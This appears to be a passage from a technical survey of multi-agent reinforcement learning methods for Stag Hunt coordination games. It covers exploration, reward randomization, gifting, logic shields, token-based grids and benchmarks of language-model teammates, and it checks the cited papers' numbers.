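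Suppose a predator's four estimates for "catch" are −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 2.5, because only the last has been trained much on joint catches. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.7. If all four estimates for staying still are −0.2, an ordinary learner stays still. With β = 1, "catch" scores 1.2 and the predator tries it. A partner next to the same prey may have similarly mixed estimates, which would make both more likely to try in the same step.

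Across 21 tasks with shared rewards, EMAX improved on independent learners by 60%, on VDN by 47% and on QMIX by 538%. The last figure suggests that QMIX learned very little in many of the tasks. In 11 tasks with individual rewards, EMAX improved on independent learners by 185%. The tasks included collecting food that may take several agents to lift, moving shelves in a warehouse and pushing boulders. Exploration accounts for only part of the gain. EMAX also averages the estimates to steady training and chooses the final action by a vote among them, and both changes contributed.

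Schäfer and colleagues didn't test EMAX on predators that are fined for failed captures, and it might perform poorly with them. If every attempt so far has ended in a fine, the estimates for "catch" will all approach the same negative number and the reason to explore will disappear. Untrained estimates differ at random, which encourages some early attempts, but the predators would need to succeed together before those differences faded.

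### Deciding which agents should act

Agents may know that a joint action is valuable and still fail to carry it out, because each has to choose without knowing what the others will do. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game with six agents. Each agent sees a private number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest numbers act and the other four don't.

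If each agent acts with probability 1/3, exactly two act in

15 × (1/3)² × (2/3)⁴ ≈ 32.9%

of rounds. No other shared probability does better. An agent can use its private number to decide, for example by acting only when it is above 2/3, but it still can't tell how many others will be above the same cut-off.

In an action-graph policy, the graph has a point for every action of every agent, such as "agent 3 acts". An attention network learns which of these actions go well together and gives each agent a summary before it chooses. All the agents then act at the same time. The method succeeded in 95.7% of rounds, while the success rates of the other methods ranged from 23.2% for QMIX to 45.0% for Böhmer and colleagues' coordination graph. With an added penalty for agents with similar numbers acting together, meant to induce relative overgeneralisation, the new method still succeeded about 96%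 of the time and the others did worse. Removing the connections between different agents' actions reduced its performance to the level of independent learners.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the coordination graph's 45% partly to chance and to its centralised training. A simpler explanation is that its agents also exchange messages before acting, so the 32.9% limit doesn't apply to them.

The game is a weak test of discovery, since six agents that each act half the time will choose the exact right combination of actions about once in 64 rounds. Two predators next to a single prey need messages less, because each can follow the rule "catch if a partner is next to the same prey". Messages could help more when several predators and prey are close together and the predators have to pair up. The new method also achieved the highest final scores in six other multi-agent tasks, but the main experiments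 don't include the predator grid.

### Hunting with unfamiliar teammates

In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (October 2026), McAlinden, Wang and colleagues restored a safe option to the predator game. One agent can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes two, and a failed attempt brings a penalty for the whole team. An agent that catches anything takes no further part, so catching a hare leaves one fewer agent to hunt stags. Some agents on each team learn, while the rest follow fixed policies that the learners may not have met before.

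The learners train with a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect. If an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely. The researchers compared a critic that receives only the learners' past observations and actions with one that also receives those of the unfamiliar teammates. The learners never get this extra information.

Both algorithms tested learned faster with the better-informed critic. With one of them, this critic raised the average score by 0.50, 0.38, 0.27 and 0.20 points for four types of unfamiliar teammate. The first three differences were statistically significant.

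A simpler game helps explain the benefit and its limits. Six agents, two of them learners, earn a point if all choose 0 or all choose 1. The other four share a tendency toward one number, and that tendency varies between episodes. If the learners already choose 0 in 80% of rounds, the better-informed critic reduces the variance of the training signal for that choice from 0.221 to 0.124, because it accounts for poor results caused by the teammates. If they choose 0 in only 20% of rounds, it raises the variance to 0.281. The same could happen with predators that seldom try to catch a stag, making their few attempts harder to learn from. The method seems better suited to agents that already hunt fairly often.

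### Arrows that must land together

Predators learn the result of a catch immediately, whereas *Off-Beat Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies hunters whose actions take different lengths of time. Two hunters stand at fixed positions on a 15×15 grid and can either shoot at a stag or wait. In one setting, the first hunter's arrow takes 14 steps to land and the second's takes 6. They catch the stag only if both arrows hit it at the same time, so the second hunter has to shoot eight steps after the first. If one arrow lands early, the hunters get a smaller reward and the stag escapes.

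An episode lasts at most 14 steps, so the first hunter must shoot immediately. If both hunters choose at random between shooting and waiting, the chance of perfect timing is 1/2 for the first and 1/512 for the second, or 1/1,024 overall. Neither hunter can see the other or knows how long the other's arrow takes.

Independent learners and VDN ended up never catching the stag. The researchers then added a memory called LeGEM, which records each hunter's past situations and actions. When a reward arrives, the algorithm searches this record for the step at which the relevant shot began and moves the reward there. If the hunters' records give different steps, it uses the later one. For a successful hunt in this setting, that would be step 8, when the second hunter shoots.

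All the methods tested learned to catch the stag much more reliably with LeGEM. LeGEM doesn't reward exploration, so the hunters must already have been hitting the stag together often enough to learn from it. They had trouble connecting the reward to shots they had taken many steps earlier. EMC, a method that rewards curiosity, failed to learn the task consistently, which fits this explanation.

TD(λ), a standard technique that spreads a reward back over earlier steps, also helped QMIX. QMIX alone caught the stag 60% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 100% at λ = 0.8 and 0.9, but VDN still failed with it.

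## Changing the payoffs during training: random rewards and gifts

Most methods for the predator game keep its payoffs and change how agents explore or learn. A designer can also change the payoffs for part of the training and then restore them. Yasir and colleagues did this by hand when they made plants worthless until their agents had learned to hunt. In 2021, Tang and colleagues proposed drawing the changes at random, a method called reward randomization:

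1. Write each agent's reward as a weighted sum of a few events, such as eating a plant or catching the stag together.
2. Draw several sets of weights at random. Each set defines a game with the same grid and rules but different payoffs.
3. Train a separate pair of agents in each altered game with ordinary policy gradient.
4. Test every pair in the original game and keep the one that scores highest.
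5. Continue training that pair in the original game. With PPO, first retrain the network that estimates future reward, because its estimates come from the wrong game.

The last step can improve the agents' technique and also tests whether their behavior persists under the original payoffs. Joint hunting can persist because it is an equilibrium of the original game.

### The odds on a payoff table

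Tang and colleagues prove two theorems about the one-shot game. Both assume that each agent's hunting probability starts at a random number between 0 and 1, and that policy gradient adjusts this probability directly.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training. Let k be what a hunter gains if its partner shows up divided by what it loses if the partner doesn't, or (h − c)/(m − g). If k is between 0 and 1, the chance of reaching joint hunting is at most

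(2k + k²) / (1 + k)²

The hunting threshold p* is 1/(1 + k), so this equals 1 − p*², the chance that at least one agent starts above the threshold.

The true chance is much lower, because one agent above the threshold is often not enough. With small learning steps, the two hunting probabilities move toward each other while their average moves away from p*. The pair therefore ends up hunting only if the average starts above p*, which has a probability of 2(1 − p*)² when p* is at least 1/2. With h = 4, c = 3 and m = 1, the figures are:

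| Payoff for hunting alone (g) | Threshold | Upper bound from the theorem | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 85.7% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 98.1% | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 99.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

When Tang and colleagues trained PPO agents with these payoffs, the agents rarely learned to hunt together, and did so less often as g fell.

By the second theorem, if all four payoffs are random numbers between −1 and 1, the chance that both players learn to hunt the stag together in at least one of N altered games is at least 1 − 0.6^N.

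This bound is slightly too high. In a quarter of the random games, hunting earns a higher reward whatever the partner does. In another quarter, joint hunting and joint foraging are both stable, and agents end up hunting in half of those. Agents therefore hunt together in 3/8 of the games, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.625^N. The proof seems to count as successes some games in which each agent prefers to do the opposite of its partner, where one of them ends up hunting alone.

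The correction makes little practical difference. Ten altered games still give a 99% chance of success, however harsh the original penalty is. Ordinary training with g = −100 would need about 24,000 restarts to reach the same chance.

In these theorems, an agent can hunt by choosing a single action. On a grid, the altered payoffs must also lead two agents to the same square at the same time.

### Monster-Hunt

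Tang and colleagues tested this on Monster-Hunt, their version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag grid, in which the stag becomes a monster and the plants become apples. A joint catch still earns each agent 5 points, but an apple earns 2 and an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2. The monster also reappears elsewhere after any meeting, even with a lone agent.

The weights for a joint catch, an apple and a lone meeting are 5, 2 and −2. Randomization draws each weight from the range −5 to 5. The table shows how agents trained with some of these weights scored in the original game. The scores seem to be the sum of both agents' rewards, because the highest is more than one agent could plausibly earn in a 50-step episode.

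| Training | Joint catch | Apple | Lone meeting | Score in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 5 | 2 | −2 | 76 |
| Original payoffs, shared between agents | 5 | 2 | −2 | 113 |
| Altered payoffs | 4 | 2 | −2 | 74 |
| Altered payoffs | 5 | 1 | −5 | 112 |
| Altered payoffs | 0 | 5 | 0 | 57 |
| Altered payoffs | 5 | 0 | 2 | 206 |
| Altered payoffs | 5 | 0 | 5 | 218 |
| Best altered pair, then trained on original payoffs | – | – | – | 258 |

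In the two best altered games, apples were worthless and agents earned points for meeting the monster alone. In random play, agents meet the monster alone much more often than they catch it together. Under the original payoffs, agents learn from these lone meetings to avoid the monster, but in these two games the meetings encourage them to approach it.

Agents reliably learned to hunt together even when meeting the monster alone earned an agent as much reward as catching it together. The likely reason is that meeting the monster alone sends it away and leaves the partner with nothing, so each agent does better by staying close to the other.

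The altered game with an apple value of 1 and a fine of 5 has a threshold of 60%, slightly above the original 57%, yet agents trained in it scored higher. This suggests that the value of the apples, more than the fine, leads agents to forage. But Tang and colleagues ran only three seeds, so one successful run could account for the difference.

They compared the full method with six others, counting all the training in altered games toward its total:

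- ordinary policy gradient;
- policy gradient with shared rewards;
- population-based training, which here meant training as many pairs as randomization did, all on the original payoffs, and keeping the best;
- a count-based novelty bonus;
- MAVEN, a centralised method for coordinated exploration;
- DIAYN, which first trains agents to behave in varied ways without any task reward.

None matched randomization, which always produced two agents that met and then walked toward the monster together. Population-based training failed, which shows that having more attempts to choose from wasn't enough on its own.

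The novelty bonus was joint, since each agent's observation included the positions of both agents, the monster and the apples. But these can be arranged in about 4.7 million ways, so almost every arrangement stays new for a long time. The bonus would have given agents little reason to prefer arrangements with both of them on the monster.

Exploration methods did better in one version of a third game, based on the online game Agar.io. Two agents can surround small, fast cells together, but the larger agent may eat its partner. When agents lost points for being eaten, population-based training and a novelty bonus sometimes found cooperation. Without that penalty, neither method found it, and their agents averaged 3.3 and 3.2 points, compared with 8.9 for randomization.

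### When removing the penalty is enough

Tang and colleagues also adapted Peysakhovich and Lerer's Escalation game, in which two agents each earn 1 point whenever they step onto the lit square together. If one agent abandons the other after a streak of L joint steps, the one left behind loses 0.9L points. The agents can leave together without a penalty, so there is an equilibrium for every streak length.

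In Escalation, setting the penalty to zero during training was enough to produce the best possible strategy, with no further training on the original payoffs. Removing the penalty doesn't make the lit square easier to find, so the agents must have been able to meet there by chance, and the penalty kept them from building on those meetings. The change may have worked so well because Escalation has no apples to draw the agents away.

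### Choosing what to vary

Randomization needs a short list of events that includes the right ones. If three weights must each have the right sign, one random draw in eight is suitable, and ten draws have a 74% chance of including at least one suitable draw. With ten such weights, only one draw in 1,024 is suitable. In Monster-Hunt, the designer already knows that joint catches, apples and lone meetings matter. In a less familiar game, working out which events to list could be most of the difficulty.

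Changing the payoffs also can't help if two agents never catch the stag together. They would learn nothing from raising its value from 5 points to 500. Removing the fine may not help either, since Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents failed on an 8×8 grid that had none. Rewarding agents for approaching the stag on their own is more promising because they can earn that reward before they coordinate. Monster-Hunt is a favorable test in this respect because the monster comes to the agents, and Tang and colleagues didn't try one that runs away.

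Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, avoid having to choose the payoffs. Their method trains one policy after another and requires each to behave differently from those before it. It measures how unfamiliar an episode is by

−Σ log π_old(a | s)

where π_old(a | s) is the probability that an earlier policy would take the same action in the same situation. Ten moves that an earlier policy would each make with probability 0.9 score about 1, while ten moves with probability 0.1 score 23.

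If an episode scores above a cut-off for every earlier policy, the agents learn from the game's ordinary rewards. Otherwise, the method replaces those rewards with bonuses for unfamiliar moves. It can also give bonuses for reaching situations where the reward differs from what a model trained on an earlier policy predicts.

If the first policy forages, a second pair of agents gets no reward for foraging in the same way, and its penalties don't count until its behavior differs enough from the first policy's. Zhou and colleagues report that this was the first method to learn the best policy in Tang and colleagues' stag-hunt games without any knowledge specific to those games. But many unfamiliar behaviors are useless, so the method still relies on agents finding the joint catch.

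### Gifts between agents

Another option is to let the agents transfer rewards to each other. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) added gifts to a one-shot Stag Hunt with h = 2 and c = m = 1. Each agent chooses whether to hunt or forage and whether to give its partner 10 points. The giver loses those 10 points, so gifts don't change the total reward.

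In a single round, an agent always gets a higher payoff by making the same choice without giving a gift. Gifts therefore add no new equilibria, and the agents should eventually stop giving.

Wang and colleagues argue that gifts reduce the risk of hunting early in training. With g = −6, a lone hunter who receives a gift ends up with 4 points instead of −6. But an agent receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, and a forager who receives one ends up with 11. On average, receiving gifts doesn't make hunting more attractive relative to foraging.

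Their equations point to a different explanation, which involves the cost of giving. Suppose an agent hunts without giving with probability a, forages without giving with probability b, and gives with probability q. Let x be its total probability of hunting, y its partner's, and γ the size of the gift. Policy gradient then changes its preference for hunting over foraging, both without a gift, at the rate

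D[a(1 − x) + bx] + γq(a − b)

where D = y(h − c) − (1 − y)(m − g) is the ordinary advantage of hunting. The second term favors whichever choice the agent already makes more often without giving. As it learns to stop giving, it falls back on that choice.

Suppose g = −6 and both agents hunt 60% of the time, so D = −2.2. If a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and q = 0.4, the first term is −0.62 and the second is +0.80. The agent therefore shifts toward hunting, even though its partner's hunting rate is far below the 87.5% threshold. This shift lasts only while the agent still gives fairly often, so the pair must enter joint hunting's basin of attraction before the shift ends.

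Wang and colleagues then trained agents with deep Q-learning, for 1,024 runs per game:

| Game | Hunting threshold | Joint hunting without gifts | Joint hunting with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, g = −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk, g = −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk, g = −10 | 91.7% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, 3 players | 87.5% | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, 4 players | 87.5% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
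| Medium risk, 10 rounds | 87.5% in a single round | 0% | 19.7% |

The results without gifts probably depend on exploration. The agents initially choose at random 30% of the time, so an agent that prefers hunting hunts only 85% of the time. That is above the low-risk threshold, so two agents that both start out preferring to hunt can keep hunting. This should happen in about a quarter of pairs, close to the observed 25.4%. The 85% rate is just below the medium-risk threshold and well below the high-risk one.

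Gifts brought the rate to about a fifth at every level of risk. At low risk, this was slightly lower than without gifts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the extra actions making exploration harder. Gifts had to be larger to help when agents lost more by hunting alone. In a run that started with frequent gifts, the agents gave less and less as they learned to hunt, and eventually stopped giving.

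These agents could hunt at any time, so the experiment doesn't test discovery. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* tested gifts in an 8×8 Stag Hunt gridworld. An agent gives its partner a larger share of its reward if the partner's action helped it more than expected. The group earned close to the maximum of 20 points for two stags, while selfish agents earned less. The average gift was only about 7% of an agent's reward, compared with 35% in a game where some agents clean a river so that others can pick apples. Because an agent can only share what it has already earned, these gifts can reward a successful hunt but can't encourage the first one.

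Money transfers also helped independent learners in *History Matters* (2026), although its game isn't a Stag Hunt. Two agents took turns deciding whether to help the other. Both learned to refuse when transfers weren't available, but helped at every opportunity when they were.

### Changing the payoffs an agent imagines

The cooperative agent that Morri and colleagues tested changes the payoffs only in its own calculations, by adding α times the reward it would expect if the roles were reversed. On their Stag Hunt table, with h = 4, c = 3, m = 2 and g = −1, a selfish agent gains by hunting only if its partner is more than 75% likely to hunt. At α = 1 this threshold falls to 25%, as it would if the agent valued its partner's reward equally with its own.

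This worked even when the two players had different payoffs, as long as both faced the same kind of game. The retaliating version did almost equally well with a PPO partner whether it had trained beforehand or learned during play.

However, the agent estimates its partner's reward from its own experience, so on a stag grid it wouldn't know that a joint catch benefits its partner until it had taken part in one.

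Other recent methods keep the payoffs fixed and change how agents learn, as Shcherbinin and colleagues did by accounting for the partner's learning. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) proposes a risk-adjusted learning rule and predicts that the rule would lower a threshold from 0.70 to 0.58. But its formula, p* − βp*(1 − p*)/Δ with β = 1 and Δ = 10, lowers the threshold only to 0.68.

### Rules instead of rewards

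Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, steer agents with rules and leave the game's rewards unchanged. A shield is a small logic program that checks an agent's possible moves before it acts. It turns the agent's policy π into

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s, a) is the probability that action a satisfies the rules in situation s, and P(safe | s) is the average of this over the agent's policy. "Safe" can mean any behavior the designer wants. If the rules allow only one move, an agent that would have made it 10% of the time now always makes it.

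The paper earlier titled *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* tests shields on a 5×5 grid. Catching the stag together earns each agent 10 points, a plant earns 2, and trying to catch the stag alone loses 2. The stag stays still until an agent steps on it. The weak shield applies only when both agents are next to the stag, and directs them to step onto it. The strong shield also directs them to walk toward the stag and wait beside it until their partner arrives.

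The table shows averages per 200-step episode over five seeds. The reward totals show that Chatterji and Acar count each catch once per hunter, which makes their stag counts twice as high.

| Agents | Plants eaten | Joint catches | Lone attempts | Reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 18.7 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Weak shield | 18.7 | 6.4 | 14.3 | 68 |
| Strong shield | 11.3 | 38.7 | 11.1 | 387 |

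The weak shield made joint catches more than a hundred times as common, even though it doesn't lead agents to the stag or stop them from eating plants. Timing the final step must therefore have been a large part of the difficulty. Lone attempts also rose, which suggests that agents approached the stag more often once some of their visits succeeded. The results varied widely between runs.

The strong shield's success is weaker evidence of learning, because its rules are nearly a complete set of instructions for hunting. The agents also kept their shields during testing, so it's unclear whether they would have hunted without them.

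Experiments with five agents give better evidence that hunting can spread beyond the shielded agents. The more agents had the strong shield, the more stags the group caught. When all five used the same neural network, shielding two of them led to much more hunting than it did in groups with separate networks. Two shielded agents can catch a stag together, and a shared network lets the other three learn from those catches. Agents that shared a network but had no shields earned the least of all.

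## Carried resources and language-model players

Like Chatterji and Acar's shields, two other settings make joint hunting less dependent on chance timing. In some grid games, players collect stag or hare tokens and settle the result when they meet later, so they never have to reach the same square in the same step. Language models can read the rules before they move, so they don't have to find the joint reward by chance to learn that it exists. If agents forage mainly because they rarely experience a joint catch, both changes should make hunting more common.

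### Tokens instead of a shared square

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of more than 50 games for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. One of them, Stag Hunt in the Matrix, has an eight-player version called Arena and a two-player version called Repeated. Players move around a map collecting stag and hare tokens. When one player hits another with an "interaction beam", both receive a reward that depends on what they hold. They then leave the map for 50 steps in Arena or 5 in Repeated, and return with their inventories reset.

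The underlying payoffs are h = 4, c = m = 2 and g = 0, so the hunting threshold is exactly 1/2. Players usually hold a mixture of tokens, however, because everyone starts with one of each kind. The share of stag tokens in a player's inventory acts as its probability of hunting. If x is that share and y is the partner's, the player's reward is

4xy + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x(2y − 1)

| Tokens the player adds | Tokens the partner adds | Player's reward | Partner's reward |
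|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hare | 1 hare | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1 stag | 1 hare | 1.56 | 2.22 |
| 1 stag | 1 stag | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 5 stags | 5 hares | 0.78 | 2.20 |
| 5 stags | 5 stags | 3.22 | 3.22 |

Unlike Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag grid, this game rewards partial cooperation. Two players who each pick up one stag token earn more than two foragers, and further stag tokens raise the reward gradually. A player who hunts alone also loses little at first, so agents can learn to hunt a little at a time.

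Random play is also much more favorable to stag hunters. If untrained players pick up both kinds of token equally often, the average partner has a stag share of 1/2, which is at the threshold and far above the 1 in 25 on a 25-square grid.

The problem of trust remains. Players collect tokens before they interact and can't see each other's inventories. Each player sees an area of 11×11 squares, so they can watch what a nearby partner picks up. In Arena, they can also look for a partner who seems to be collecting stags. But any player can start an exchange by firing the beam, so a hunter can't refuse one with a forager.

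Agapiou and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents for a billion steps each. Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones across the whole collection, but they did best in a few games, including this one. The theory predicts an advantage in this game because weighting both players' rewards equally lowers the two-player threshold from 1/2 to 1/4, well below the stag share that random collecting produces.

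The scores come from games with unfamiliar partners, though, so they also depend on how well an agent adapts. Some partners always hunt, and some always forage. Others hunt until someone forages against them, then forage for the rest of the episode. One starts by foraging and switches to copying the agent's choices only if the agent punishes it.

### Risk aversion on a 9×9 grid

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* adapts this game to a 9×9 grid with episodes of 75 steps. Stags lie in the four corners, and hares lie next to the starting points. An agent picks up a stag or hare by walking over it, carries only one at a time, and can swap it by walking over the other kind. When two adjacent agents are both carrying something, either can choose "interact". Two stags earn each agent 4 points, and two hares earn each 2. If one agent has a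 stag and the other a hare, the agent with the hare gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. Both then return to a starting point empty-handed, so they can complete several exchanges in an episode.

One agent can pick up a stag at step 10 and its partner can pick up another at step 25. They still have to meet, but they can meet anywhere, and only one of them has to choose "interact". The only downside to picking up a stag is the time it takes.

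Letting agents carry resources doesn't necessarily make joint rewards more frequent. Suppose both agents already carry tokens, are on random squares of an open 9×9 grid and choose among their six actions at random. They complete about one exchange per episode. Hares are closer to the start, so suppose each agent carries a stag one time in five. They then hunt together about once in 25 episodes. If they instead had to stand on the same one of four stags in the same step, they would do so about once in 22 episodes.

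The larger difference is in how often an attempt succeeds. In a fifth of exchanges, an agent carrying a stag finds that its partner has one too, whereas an agent standing on a stag would find its partner on the same square 1 time in 81. Agents that carry resources would therefore get much less evidence that hunting fails. But one in five is below the threshold of 1/2, so early experience can still favor hares.

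The agents also face less uncertainty than in Melting Pot because they can see what their partner is carrying. A hunter that sees its partner carrying a hare can keep its distance or go and swap its stag for a hare. But it may not have time, since a forager earns 2 points from any exchange and can start one as soon as the two are next to each other.

The researchers trained agents with several levels of risk aversion. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt together and earned about 60 points per episode as a team. Highly risk-averse pairs settled on hares and earned about 20. Two comparison algorithms without risk aversion also learned to hunt and earned returns between these two. In these experiments, a low value of the risk parameter τ means strong risk aversion, but the paper's worked example of the formula uses the opposite convention.

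The paper calls joint foraging risk-dominant, but a threshold of exactly 1/2 makes it a tie. Risk aversion breaks the tie. With these payoffs, the risk-sensitive threshold that Mohammadi and colleagues use simplifies to

p*(β) = 1/(1 + e^(2β))

where a negative β means risk aversion. The threshold rises from 50% at β = 0 to 73% at β = −0.5 and 88% at β = −1. Even mild aversion therefore makes foraging risk-dominant.

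The agents' attitude to risk decided the outcome here, on a single grid with fixed payoffs, whereas the stag's movement decided it in Yasir and colleagues' grids. Agents can therefore end up foraging because of how they weigh the payoffs, even when they don't have to reach a stag in the same step. However, the agents may not all have experienced joint hunting equally often, because a pair that settles on hares early will seldom find out what two stags are worth.

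The gap is also oddly large. The hunters earned three times as much as the foragers, although two stags are worth only twice as much as two hares. The foragers must have completed fewer exchanges or often held different tokens, even though hares were closer. Strong risk aversion may therefore have made them worse at the game in general.

These agents also had more help than independent learners. The algorithm estimated the value of joint actions and computed an equilibrium from those estimates at each step. It also gave them an exploration bonus and the distances to the nearest stag and hare. The researchers used only one random seed.

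They also tested how trained agents coped with an unreliable partner, which repeated one fixed action in a certain share of steps. Foragers kept most of their return, while hunters lost much of theirs. This comparison favors the foragers because it measures each pair's loss relative to its own starting return. Hunters who start at 60 points could lose two-thirds of their return and still match foragers who lose nothing.

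### Telling a language model about the stag

*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) tested language models on a 5×5 grid with two hunters, one stag and two hares. The models had no training in the game and saw no picture of the board. The prompt stated that hunting the stag with the second player earned 5 points and capturing a hare earned 1. It also gave four distances, from each hunter to the stag and to that hunter's nearest hare. The model had to answer with one word, "Stag" or "Hare".

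The researchers used 15 board positions from an earlier study, in which 30 people with little knowledge of game theory and two expert judges had faced the same choice. They measured agreement with the judges by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The larger version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.60 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.58, compared with 0.07 for the people. A smaller version of Llama answered "Stag" most of the time and agreed poorly with the judges.

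The larger models chose sensibly between the stag and a hare without ever having caught either. But Justus and Baber wanted models that could stand in for human teammates, so resembling experts is a drawback if ordinary people choose very differently. They also acknowledge that a test with four distances and two rewards may favor a model that applies a fixed rule.

In a second experiment, they added "You are risk averse" or its opposite to the prompt. In one example, the model's hunter was five steps from the stag and two from a hare, while its partner was one step from the stag. The model chose the stag with the original prompt and the hare when told it was risk averse. Both larger models shifted in the requested direction. Without either added sentence, Llama was roughly neutral and Mixtral leaned toward hares. This is weaker evidence of risk sensitivity than the 9×9 experiment, where agents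 learned the consequences of risk aversion through training, because a language model may simply associate "risk averse" with the safer-sounding answer.

The published payoffs also contain a mistake, giving 1 point to a lone stag hunter and nothing to a partner who captures a hare. Hunting stag would then never earn less than capturing a hare, so the game wouldn't be a Stag Hunt. The two numbers are probably swapped, since a hare is worth 1 point in the prompt. The prompt doesn't include a lone stag hunter's score. If that score is zero, the threshold is 20%.

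Finally, the models controlled a hunter one move at a time. The prompt now gave directions as well as distances, and a scripted partner headed for either a hare or the stag. The models took routes similar to those of human players, although the researchers show only example paths and don't measure the similarity. A round ended once both hunters had reached a target, so they didn't have to arrive together. The experiment shows that a language model can walk to a stag when told where it is. It didn't test whether two models can arrange to meet there.

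### When the models must act together

A newer benchmark tests this directly. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, put teams of three into ALEM, a survival game on a grid where agents mine, build, craft and fight. Some of its tasks involve several agents:

- **Soft tasks** resemble a Stag Hunt, with a safe payoff for acting alone and a larger bonus for acting together.
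- **Hard tasks** give no reward unless enough agents act on the same target in the same step.
- **Handovers** let one agent start a task and another finish it within a few steps.

The researchers tested 13 language models in teams, each made up of copies of one model. The models received the rules and could send messages and keep notes, but had no training in the game. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that some of the teams earned at the highest difficulty setting. For comparison, it also includes results for agents trained by reinforcement learning and for a single session played by three of the researchers.

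| Team | Ordinary tasks | Joint tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without messages | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B without messages | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 |

Gemma earned only 0.7% of the joint reward when it received just the rules of the game on which ALEM is based, but 8.8% when it also received ALEM's coordination rules and cues about which targets needed several agents. Gemini, with no practice, matched agents that had trained for a billion steps. The trained agents earned none of the reward for construction tasks, where a team must gather materials, meet at a site and often build in the same step. Gemini earned 7% of it, which suggests that written rules can help with long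 sequences of actions that agents rarely complete by trial and error.

The models knew that the hard tasks needed several agents, but this knowledge was far from enough. Averaged over three difficulty settings, Gemini earned 18% of the reward for hard tasks that required simultaneous action, and the next-best models earned 9%. Handovers were easier. Ignorance of the joint reward cannot explain the low scores, and neither can a preference for acting alone, because the hard tasks offered no safe payoff for doing so. The agents still had to choose a target, get into position and agree on a moment to act.

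Without messages, Gemini's and Gemma's scores on joint tasks fell by more than half, while their scores on ordinary tasks, which a player can do alone, changed much less. About 36% of Gemini's messages coordinated timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's. GPT-5.4 was better than Gemma at ordinary tasks but earned less than half as much from joint ones.

The low percentages partly reflect the size of the game. The three researchers earned 18.9% of the joint reward in 455 of a possible 10,000 steps. The strongest language models tested date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

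### Ten players who know the rules

Players who know the rules and don't have to find a stag may still choose the safe option if they doubt that the others will hunt. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) includes a Stag Hunt without a grid, in which ten language-model agents choose between stag and hare for 20 rounds. Choosing stag gives an agent 20 points if all ten choose it and nothing otherwise, while choosing hare always gives 12.

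An agent should hunt only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that all nine others will. If the others choose independently, each must hunt with a probability of about 94.5%. An agent that expects each of them to hunt 90% of the time would average only 7.7 points from the stag, so it should take the hare. The required probability is lower with fewer players. In the four-player game of *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), where a joint hunt is worth 10 and a hare is worth 3, each partner needs to hunt with a probability of only 67%.

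The agents in Ilami and Heydari's experiment, all copies of a small model called Qwen2.5, coordinated on the stag almost regardless of how much they saw of one another's past choices. In other groups, players' expectations could still discourage hunting. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies repeated Stag Hunts among language models, notes that a player who sees less cooperation thinks the others are less likely to hunt, which may make foraging the better choice.

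Copies of one model may also agree more easily because they tend to respond alike. Tessera and colleagues tested six teams that combined different models, and all six earned less from joint tasks than the average for the same models when each played with copies of itself.
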